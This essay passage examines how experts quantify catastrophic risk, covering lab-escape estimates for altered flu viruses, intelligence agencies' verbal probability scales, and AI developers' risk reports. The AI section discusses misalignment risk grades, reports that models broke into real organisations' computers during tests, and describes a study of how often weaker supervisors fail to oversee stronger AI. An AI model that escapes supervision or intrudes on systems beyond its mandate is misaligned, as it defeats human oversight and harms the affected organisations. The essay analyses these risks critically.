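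Much of the 700-fold difference comes from different definitions of a year of work. Fouchier divided infections by the number of people with permission to enter the laboratories, some of whom may hardly ever have gone in, while Lipsitch and Inglesby divided by hours worked. This choice accounts for a factor of about 175. The remaining factor of four comes from replacing four infections, none of them viral, with fewer than one.

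In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that observing zero infections does not justify using one as the upper limit. By the rule of three, a record of no infections in 70,000 years of work is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 70,000. They also pointed out that many laboratories do not routinely test their staff for infection, so the official count is probably too low.

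They agreed that Fouchier's safety measures should lower the risk estimate but called the factor of 10 arbitrary. Fouchier himself had admitted that nobody knew the true size of the effect. Based on the clinical evidence, they thought that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine would help only if someone noticed the infection before it spread.

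Their most important objection was that one mistake can defeat several safeguards together. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had sent out material from high-containment laboratories believing it was harmless or free of a dangerous flu virus, so the people who received it had no reason to take precautions. In such a case, Fouchier's cabinets, vaccinations and quarantine rules would all fail for the same reason.

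If Fouchier's starting rate of 1 infection in 70,000 years is correct, but only one infection in a thousand bypasses all his safeguards, the risk would be about 1,500 times higher than he calculated. Almost all of it would come from the accidents he left out. His estimate has the same weakness as a very small bound from a collider safety argument.

Fouchier had some good arguments. Lipsitch and Inglesby used averages from other laboratories, whereas his staff handled the virus only through gloves fitted to sealed boxes. Nobody had recorded an infection during a decade of such transmission studies. When Klotz (2015) also challenged his figures, Fouchier (2015) answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* that Klotz had not explained how to adjust the numbers for these precautions. That complaint is fair, and Lipsitch and Inglesby left the adjustment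 to impartial assessors. But it supports a wide range of estimates rather than a single figure of "once in 33 billion years".

Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he had earlier described it as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If ferret experiments are a poor guide to what happens in people, they are also less useful for predicting pandemics, so the argument lowers the estimated benefits as well as the estimated risk. Fouchier thought scientists could still learn from the experiments how viruses travel through the air.

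Fouchier published his estimate only after critics had published alarming numbers and the government had stopped funding the research. Until then, its supporters had only called it "safe". By his own account, the effect of his safety measures was still unknown. Weak data had evidently not made an estimate impossible, and he was willing to publish one that helped his case. His opponents already wanted the experiments stopped, so their estimates warrant similar but milder suspicion.

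### Relative and absolute risk

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to carry out the impartial assessment. The firm's 2016 report quantified how changes to a virus, such as making it more transmissible, would alter the danger of an accident. It mostly compared altered viruses with existing ones and did not try to establish the absolute chance of a pandemic, because data on laboratory accidents and human error were so poor.

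There is a good mathematical reason for this choice. Suppose that an altered virus is ten times as likely as the original to spread widely after an accident, and would kill five times as many people if it did. If the same staff handle both viruses in the same laboratory, the accident rate cancels out:

(accident rate × 10 × 5) ÷ (accident rate × 1 × 1) = 50

The altered virus is 50 times as dangerous whether accidents happen every year or every million years. Lipsitch and Inglesby could agree with Fouchier on this ratio while disagreeing by a factor of billions about the risk. A funder can use such ratios to rank experiments and see which alterations need the strongest safeguards.

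But a funder can't decide from a ratio alone whether to pay for the experiment. A fiftyfold increase in risk may be negligible or intolerable, depending on the initial risk. A comparison can also rely on an absolute estimate without anyone noticing. Fouchier argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, which has produced one about every 30 years, or 3.3% a year. Klotz counted 30 laboratories in the field, which at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would together have a 0.3% to 3% chance of starting a pandemic each year. The top of that range is nearly as high as the natural rate, so Fouchier's comparison holds only if his absolute estimate is roughly right. DHS had made a cruder version of the same mistake in Kansas.

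The technical objection to an absolute figure is stronger here than it was for NASA's boosters, because the estimates differed by a factor of billions. Funders could address this by making it a condition of every grant that laboratories report accidents, record hours worked and test staff for infection. Without such records, the next assessor will again have a shortage of data as an excuse, much as NASA had its missing running times.

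Funders may also have institutional reasons to avoid estimating the absolute probability of an escape. They are used to checking whether a laboratory meets a safety standard, and certification does not include a probability. A funder that publishes a high estimate also has to explain why it is paying for the work. These reasons do not prove that the NIH wanted to avoid an absolute estimate, and the poor data are enough to explain Gryphon's choice.

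### What funders have to estimate now

In May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board, drawing on Gryphon's work, recommended an extra review before funding for the small share of experiments likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It did not set a maximum probability of escape. The NIH ended the pause in December 2017 under rules by which reviewers judged whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks, which they could do without giving a number.

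In May 2025 an executive order required federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had revised or replaced the existing policy. The order did not require funders to estimate the probability of an escape. Officials can impose a ban without that estimate, but they still have to decide which experiments are dangerous enough to fall under it.

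## Intelligence analysts and the preference for words over numbers

Research funders can often avoid estimating the probability of a disaster, but estimating probabilities is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job. Much of what analysts' readers want to know is secret or has not happened yet, so analysts have to judge how likely it is. American analysts have argued since the early 1950s about whether to express these judgements in numbers, and researchers have tested some of their arguments.

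### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates concluded that there was "a serious possibility" that the Soviet Union or its allies would invade Yugoslavia that year. A few days later the State Department's head of policy planning asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. (Sherman Kent is not the physicist Kent who criticised the collider bounds.)

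In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls asking the colleagues who had approved the wording what chance of an attack they had in mind. One had meant about 20%, another 80%, and the rest something in between, so they had approved the same sentence while disagreeing about the risk. The attack never came. That outcome was four times as likely if the chance of attack was 20% as if it was 80%, but one outcome can't show who was right.

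A similar phrase did more damage ten years later. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff judged a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement and approved the invasion, which failed.

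### Kent's scale and the poets

After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of the words analysts used for probability. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but decided that intelligence data could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five bands. Kent reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted analysts to stop adding words like "serious" or "distinct" to it. Readers could then tell whether an analyst was declining to estimate or thought the chance was low.

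Some of Kent's colleagues liked the scale, some laughed at it, and some never bothered to learn what it was. Kent called his most serious opponents "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets also liked phrases such as "may well" because these suggested some likelihood when the evidence could not support "probably". Their best argument was that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent said he deplored this but admitted it was true.

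Rank also made Kent's agreed vocabulary hard to enforce. The heads of the CIA rewrote sentences at the final meeting, and no junior analyst would tell them that their wording broke the rules. Kent gave up on the vocabulary. When the CIA later republished his essay, it added that his efforts to quantify intelligence judgements "did not prevail".

### The scales in force today

The American and British governments have since adopted official scales with more bands than Kent's. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the American scale. Later amendments dealt with training and an ombudsman and did not change the scale. The British scale appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which had no listed updates by June 2026.

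| Kent, 1964 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not, about 2–12% | Almost no chance or remote, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% |
| | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% |
| Probably not, about 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% |
| Chances about even, about 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to just under 50% |
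| Probable, about 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% |
| | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, about 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to just under 100% |

A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. But either scale would have prevented the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia if everyone had followed it, because no band on either is nearly as wide as 20% to 80%.

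The scales are much less useful for rare catastrophes. Britain's "remote chance" covers both 1 in 20 and 1 in a million, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. NASA's engineers and managers disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of losing a shuttle, but a British analyst would have to call both estimates remote. The term also doesn't specify a unit, such as per year or per launch.

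In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood, and gave them a list of 34 terms to use instead. An analyst there who writes "unlikely" may be following this rule rather than her own preference.

Official scales do not seem to have made analysts much more consistent. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former American analyst reports that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the official framework. The writer wants four bands instead of seven, but exaggerates in complaining that analysts have to make distinctions of five percentage points, since most of the American bands are 10 to 25 points wide.

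Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted the words that American estimates had used to express probability since the 1950s and found that "will" was by far the most common. The choice of terms may be part of the problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood verbal scales better when researchers had based them on evidence of how people interpret the words.

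Analysts also grade their confidence in a judgment, which is separate from its probability. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But readers easily take "high confidence" to mean "very likely". In 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia's president had tried to help Donald Trump win the US election, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. None of the three agencies gave a probability. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, has concluded that this language caused problems for analysts and their customers.

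### Writers prefer words and readers prefer numbers

People generally prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the "preference paradox", and Wallsten and colleagues reported the same pattern in 1993. The Yugoslav estimate fits the pattern, because its writers were content with a phrase until a reader asked for the odds. This preference differs from information avoidance because the writer already has an opinion about the odds and is choosing how much of it to reveal.

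In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether words or numbers work better, rather than which people prefer. The participants were 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers, and about 3,000 online workers. In the first experiment, people read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces. Half saw the risks in words and half saw the equivalent percentages. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

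Numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points among the online workers, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers create an illusion of rigour. In one group of 199 officials, who read only about the hostage rescue, support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But in the main group of 208 officials, who read all three scenarios, support for acting fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that numbers did not make officials reckless, but they give less support to the idea that numbers made officials careful.

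Friedman and colleagues left open why numbers had this effect. It may be because people can multiply numbers. In one version of the hostage story, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and an 80% chance of rescuing them alive if they were. The chance of success was therefore 65% × 80% = 52%, which is much less attractive than "likely" followed by "very likely". The percentages may also have been higher than readers would have guessed from the words. The numerical version gave a 35% chance of harming civilians where the verbal version used "unlikely". Kent had similarly warned that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would sound more dismissive than the writer intended.

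### Officials who had to produce the estimates

The second experiment is more relevant to organisations that resist quantifying a risk, because the participants had to make their own estimates. They judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered with percentages, and half chose from seven phrases.

Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the estimate and what happened, so lower scores are better. If an analyst gives something a 90% chance, she scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it is true and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it is false. Among the officials, those who used numbers scored 14% worse on average than those who used words. Among the online workers, the difference was 11%. Other ways of translating the words into numbers gave smaller gaps, but the people who used numbers still scored worse.

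Officials seem to have been less accurate with numbers because they chose more extreme estimates when free to pick any percentage. Their estimates were on average 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. Most of the loss of accuracy came from the less accurate participants, and the more accurate half did not differ significantly between the two formats.

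The comparison was also somewhat biased against numerical estimates. To score both groups in the same way, the researchers replaced each percentage with the average value of the matching phrase, so extra precision in the percentages could not improve the score. The experiment therefore shows that asking for numbers can make careless estimators overconfident, but it does not show whether a good estimator's extra precision is useful.

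### What rounding loses

Friedman and colleagues tested how replacing percentages with verbal labels affects the accuracy of forecasts. They used data from a forecasting contest that a research agency of the US intelligence services funded between 2011 and 2015. The data included 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers scored the original percentages, rounded each to the middle of the range covered by a verbal label, and scored them again.

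| Rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The current American scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands, an older American scale | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, like "we assess" or its opposite | 31.4% | 562.0% |

(Superforecasters were the best 2% of participants each year. Their percentages look dramatic partly because their original errors were so small, and their median losses were much lower.)

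Friedman and colleagues emphasise that vagueness consistently loses information, but the current American scale loses very little for most people. A sentence that begins "we assess" and gives no likelihood loses far more. The results therefore give much stronger support for replacing vague phrases with a scale than for replacing the scale with exact percentages.

Rounding forecasts to seven equal bands reduced skilled forecasters' accuracy most near the ends of the probability scale. Superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average for forecasts below about 14%, but only 2% worse for forecasts near 50%. Across all forecasters, rounding the lowest forecasts slightly improved the median score, apparently because many people had been too sure that an event would not happen.

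Even so, the study did not measure how much accuracy rounding loses at very low probabilities. The lowest bands ran from 0 to 14% on one scale and from 0 to 5% on the other. The questions had to resolve during the contest, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the closing date. If all 380 questions had concerned rare disasters and none had happened, the upper limit on their rate, by the rule of three, would still have been 3/380, or about 0.8%. The contest therefore could not have shown whether anyone can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk.

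The Brier score would have hidden most of the loss in any case. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nobody can reduce the first part, p(1 − p), so rounding adds (q − p)² to the score. Rounding 1 in 10,000 up to 3%, the middle of the lowest American band, overstates the risk 300 times but adds only 0.0009. Rounding 40% down to 32.5% adds 0.0056, about six times as much.

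Rounding a small probability can greatly change how much a precaution is worth. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, it is worth spending up to $100,000 to prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of it, and up to $30 million to prevent a 3% chance. Rounding probably matters most for rare catastrophes, but this follows from the arithmetic rather than from the forecasting data.

### Testing the analysts' reasons

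Analysts most often say they avoid numbers because numbers suggest false precision. The UK government says it uses words so that readers will not take its judgements as "overly precise", since most are not based on quantitative data. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond the analyst's conviction. The tournament's results give him some support. On a typical question, forecasters as a group could use only about six distinct levels of probability, although the average superforecaster could use about eleven.

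But like other technical objections, this one counts more against a single figure than against a range. An American analyst who writes "unlikely" has already had to put the chance between 20% and 45%, and could write that range in the report. The range would be no more precise than the word, but much harder to misread.

The experiments with officials suggest that the greater danger lies with the writer, who may become overconfident when she has to give a number. Training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. In the tournament, an hour's training helped people make finer distinctions. Education and mathematical ability made little difference, so Kent's poets can't easily use weak mathematics as a reason to avoid numbers.

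Analysts may also fear blame for being wrong. Kent admitted that he and his colleagues looked for phrases that sounded definite but absolved them of responsibility. In its rules, ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "to minimize the risk of being wrong", which suggests that some are tempted to.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reasoned that if analysts fear blame, using numbers should make them hedge more, because they can't reinterpret a percentage afterwards. They found that numbers made people hedge less. But nobody's career depended on their answers to the survey, so it could not properly test whether analysts fear blame. Evidence from working analysts fits that explanation better. Mandel and Barnes checked a large set of Canadian intelligence forecasts and found that the analysts were quite accurate but not confident enough, as one would expect if they feared blame,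 although ordinary caution could also explain the result.

Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that explicit probabilities can be "politically defensible". This is plausible for an analyst who makes hundreds of forecasts, because she can show that the things she called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. But someone who puts a single catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and then sees it happen has no comparable record, and few people would accept that she was merely unlucky. Fear of blame is therefore a more understandable reason for avoiding numbers on rare catastrophes than on ordinary questions.

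The last worry is that people will repeat a number without its caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables about a foreign country's future nuclear weapons from almost no evidence. It printed a notice across them in red, forbidding their use without the full cautionary text. None of the experiments tested this danger, but the history of Compton's "three in a million" suggests that it is real.

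Verbal estimates also lose their context, though. When the Joint Chiefs turned 30% into "a fair chance", Kennedy received neither the number nor the doubt behind it. An analyst who gives a number can at least put a range and its main assumption in the same sentence, so that anyone quoting the figure would have to cut part of the sentence to mislead readers.

### The market the Pentagon cancelled

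In 2003 political opposition led the Pentagon to abandon a planned source of numerical estimates. Its research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would buy and sell contracts on political events in the Middle East. A contract that pays $1 if a government falls, and trades at 12 cents, would imply a chance of about 12%. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the plan as a scheme for betting on terrorism and assassination. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began.

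One day was too short to find out whether the prices would have been accurate. Some critics objected on practical grounds that terrorists might profit by trading on their own plans, but the main complaint was that it was indecent for a government to let people make money from killings. Better data would not have resolved that complaint. The outrage resembled the jurors' anger at car makers who had put a price on a life, though it came before any harm had occurred.

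The market would probably have been a poor guide to rare catastrophes anyway. A contract that pays $1 if a 1 in 10,000 event happens is worth a hundredth of a cent. If it trades at one cent, the price overstates the risk a hundredfold, but a trader who sells it has to set aside 99 cents to earn at most one, so few would bother to correct the price.

The outrage does not seem to have been about probabilities themselves. Eight years later the intelligence services began funding the forecasting tournament, in which forecasters estimated the probability of nuclear tests and of governments falling. The team that ran the forecasting also ran a prediction market.

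## AI developers and the missing probability

Like intelligence analysts, the companies that build the most capable AI systems usually describe the chance of a catastrophe in words. They worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a devastating cyberattack, or act against its developers in ways they could not stop. These companies publish many numbers about their models, and some of their leaders will give a percentage for the end of humanity when speaking for themselves. But the companies do not publish their own estimates of how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe.

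### What the companies measure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, in the company's report, an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had scored 50.3%.

Developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic would start to worry about AI improving itself once AI had doubled the pace of progress. OpenAI's threshold is higher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months.

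Some companies also put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. xAI mentions more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI mentions thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The companies say what could go wrong and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is, which is the second of the risk analyst's three questions.

Outsiders can dispute a numerical threshold much more easily than they can show that a risk is no longer "low". Anthropic judged that its models had not yet doubled the pace of progress, though it said it was less confident about this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's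 early-warning threshold.

### From "very low" to "low"

Since 2025, Anthropic has graded the risk from misalignment, which roughly means a model acting against its developers' intentions. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic called it "very low but not negligible" in early 2026, and by April "very low, but higher than" for previous models. It raised the grade to "low" in its August report and kept it there in September in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks.

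SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computers during tests. According to thezvi, the argument in the August report still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. These reasons are compatible, since the incidents would have given Anthropic reason to be less confident.

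The new grade shows that Anthropic is more worried than before, but not how much more, or whether the grade applies to a year or to a model's whole period of use. The report has a section of definitions, but none of the ones thezvi discusses gives "low" a numerical range. Phrases like "very low but not negligible" resemble the variants of "possible" that Sherman Kent wanted analysts to stop using.

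Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the overall grade with eight claims, most of which it also grades in words. In thezvi's account, Anthropic breaks each part of the risk down as follows:

chance that a kind of misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

This is an ordinary risk formula, so we can put numbers into it. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, unknown misalignment across a broad range of situations. If they do, it thinks its precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. On the scale used by American intelligence agencies, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and "likely", the closest match for "somewhat likely", means 55–80%. Multiplying the chance of misalignment by the 20–45% chance that the precautions fail would then give between 1% and 9%, before allowing for how much harm such a model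 would do. But if "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the result is between 1 in 50,000 and about 1 in 22,000. Readers can't tell which range is closer to what Anthropic means.

Verbal risk grades are also difficult to add up. As thezvi points out, Anthropic grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" whatever the other claims showed. Several "low" risks might together deserve a worse grade, but nobody can check this without numbers.

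Anthropic's earlier grade for another risk shows that a verbal grade may depend little on the evidence given for it. In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research "very low". METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the grade, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating an important field supported it. METR might have agreed less readily with a figure of 1 in 10,000.

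### Percentages in people's own names

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going very badly with AI at 25%. Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said he personally thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*.

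Hubinger's figure is consistent with Anthropic's grade of "low". The August report covered only the models Anthropic had by mid-July, whereas Hubinger was talking about ten years of future models, presumably from every developer. Today's models could be fairly safe even if later ones may kill us. But most people who ask about the danger of AI probably want to know about the later models, which Anthropic's grade doesn't cover.

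These personal estimates do not commit the companies to anything. Amodei does not have to show how he reached 25%, and Anthropic has not promised to stop if he raises it to 30%. Still, fear of embarrassment can't be the whole reason there is no company figure, because these AI leaders stated alarming numbers in public. David Manheim's disease experts, by contrast, gave estimates in private but did not want to be quoted.

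### Scoring the safety frameworks

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks explaining how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard.

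Several criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. A company can get credit for describing in words an outcome it must prevent. For full marks, it also has to state a tolerance in terms of probability and severity. For example, it might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. The criteria also cover whether the company took outside advice on the limit and justified any departure from industry norms.

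No company stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity. Meta, OpenAI and Magic, a smaller developer, came closest, and each scored 10%. Meta received its score because it hoped to encourage research on quantifying risks, and the other two received theirs because they put rough numbers on severe harm. On risk tolerance overall, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the others scored below 10%.

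The table gives the overall scores, along with those for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that includes risk tolerance.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
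| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that copied the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow rules about committees and audits from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. This gives the technical objection some support, but a company doesn't need a new scientific method to decide how much risk it will accept.

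The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. A company could also score well by stating a tolerance that was far too high. Scoring involves judgement, so the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. Anthropic has since replaced the framework that SaferAI assessed. SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. It also develops quantitative risk models, so its criteria are likely to favour them.

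Stelling and colleagues quote Cohere as excluding the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considered studies of how likely this was immature. They also quote Google DeepMind, which set no limit on acceptable risk from misalignment because it regarded its thresholds for this as exploratory. Both companies had reasonable doubts about the science. But a company that leaves a risk out because it can't estimate the probability ends up treating the risk much as if the probability were zero. TEPCO did something similar when it published accident probabilities that left out tsunamis.

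OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against what competitors do. Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without similar protection, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Like the relative risk estimates for altered influenza viruses, this reasoning overlooks the total risk, which could be unacceptable even if each of ten companies was correct that it added little.

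### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but the estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A company can therefore call a harm unlikely but severe without giving a number for either. The Code still makes signatories address likelihood, which many had avoided in their frameworks.

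California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The law defines a catastrophe partly by its size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but does not require developers to state its probability. The fines may even discourage them from stating one. If a company promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, a prosecutor would have a definite limit to enforce, whereas it is very hard to prove that a company broke a promise to keep risk "low".

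Aviation regulators are far more demanding. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach that total. Regulators can enforce such a limit because engineers have failure records for the parts, but AI developers mostly lack comparable records.

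### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT called on AI companies to calculate the chance that humanity would lose control of a superintelligent AI. They named this chance the Compton constant, after the probability of igniting the atmosphere that is attributed to Arthur Compton, though he probably never calculated it. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies raced to build such systems.

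He and his students had studied one proposed safeguard, in which a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. They treated supervision as a contest and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, the expected score of a player rated d points below the opponent is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

A supervisor rated 400 points below the AI it is watching would win about 1 time in 11. But a gap in general ability may matter more in some tasks than in others, so the researchers measured how language models performed in four games between a supervisor and an opponent. They then calculated how many intermediate supervisors would give the best chance of success. With a 400-point gap in general ability, supervision succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

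These results alone do not establish a 90% chance of losing control of the world. To reach that figure, one must also assume that real supervision resembles the harder games (supervision failed only 48% of the time in the debating game), that the gap in ability will be about 400 points or more, that developers will rely on this safeguard alone, and that a failure would be permanent. Tegmark may have good reasons for believing all this, but the games did not test most of it. The calculation is more useful for showing how quickly supervision gets harder as the gap grows.

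### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of AI causing human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. They say forecasters have no past cases to count and no established theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, so the estimates rest only on personal judgement that nobody can check. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

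Surveys of experts partly support them. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that in a survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers for the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. A government that used the mean would therefore plan for about three times the risk of one that used the median.

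Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their answers were much closer together. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, since Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce the human estimates in their training data. A company could easily use this method to get a number that looks respectable.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Dark Speculation*. An analyst usually assigns probabilities to a list of possible outcomes, but many of the harms AI might cause are ones nobody has thought of yet. The analyst could add a line for "everything else", but would have no good way to estimate its probability. Drug regulators are in a better position because doctors already know what liver damage looks like, so regulators only have to find out how often a new drug causes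 it.

Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write detailed stories about possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive. Insurers can evidently estimate losses from an event that has never happened when the government asks them to, but the programme did not ask for the event's likelihood, which is harder to estimate and is the part that AI companies leave out.

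Narayanan and Kapoor are right to object to any single figure for the probability of extinction, but their objection applies equally to calling that probability "low". It applies much less to narrower questions, such as how much damage criminals will do with the help of a particular model. Some precautions are cheap enough to be worthwhile at almost any level of risk, but a government deciding whether to ban a technology needs at least a rough idea of how dangerous it is.

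### Building an estimate step by step

Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, have developed a method for these narrower questions. They specify who attacks, what they attack and how, then break that scenario into quantities that somebody could estimate. For a cyberattack, these are how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance of succeeding at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

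Third, the analysts estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Fourth, they choose indicators of how much a model might help, such as its score on a test of hacking skills. Fifth, they ask experts how a given score would change each quantity. The experts give a most likely value and a range, see one another's reasoning, and can then revise their answers. Finally, a computer combines the estimates into a total.

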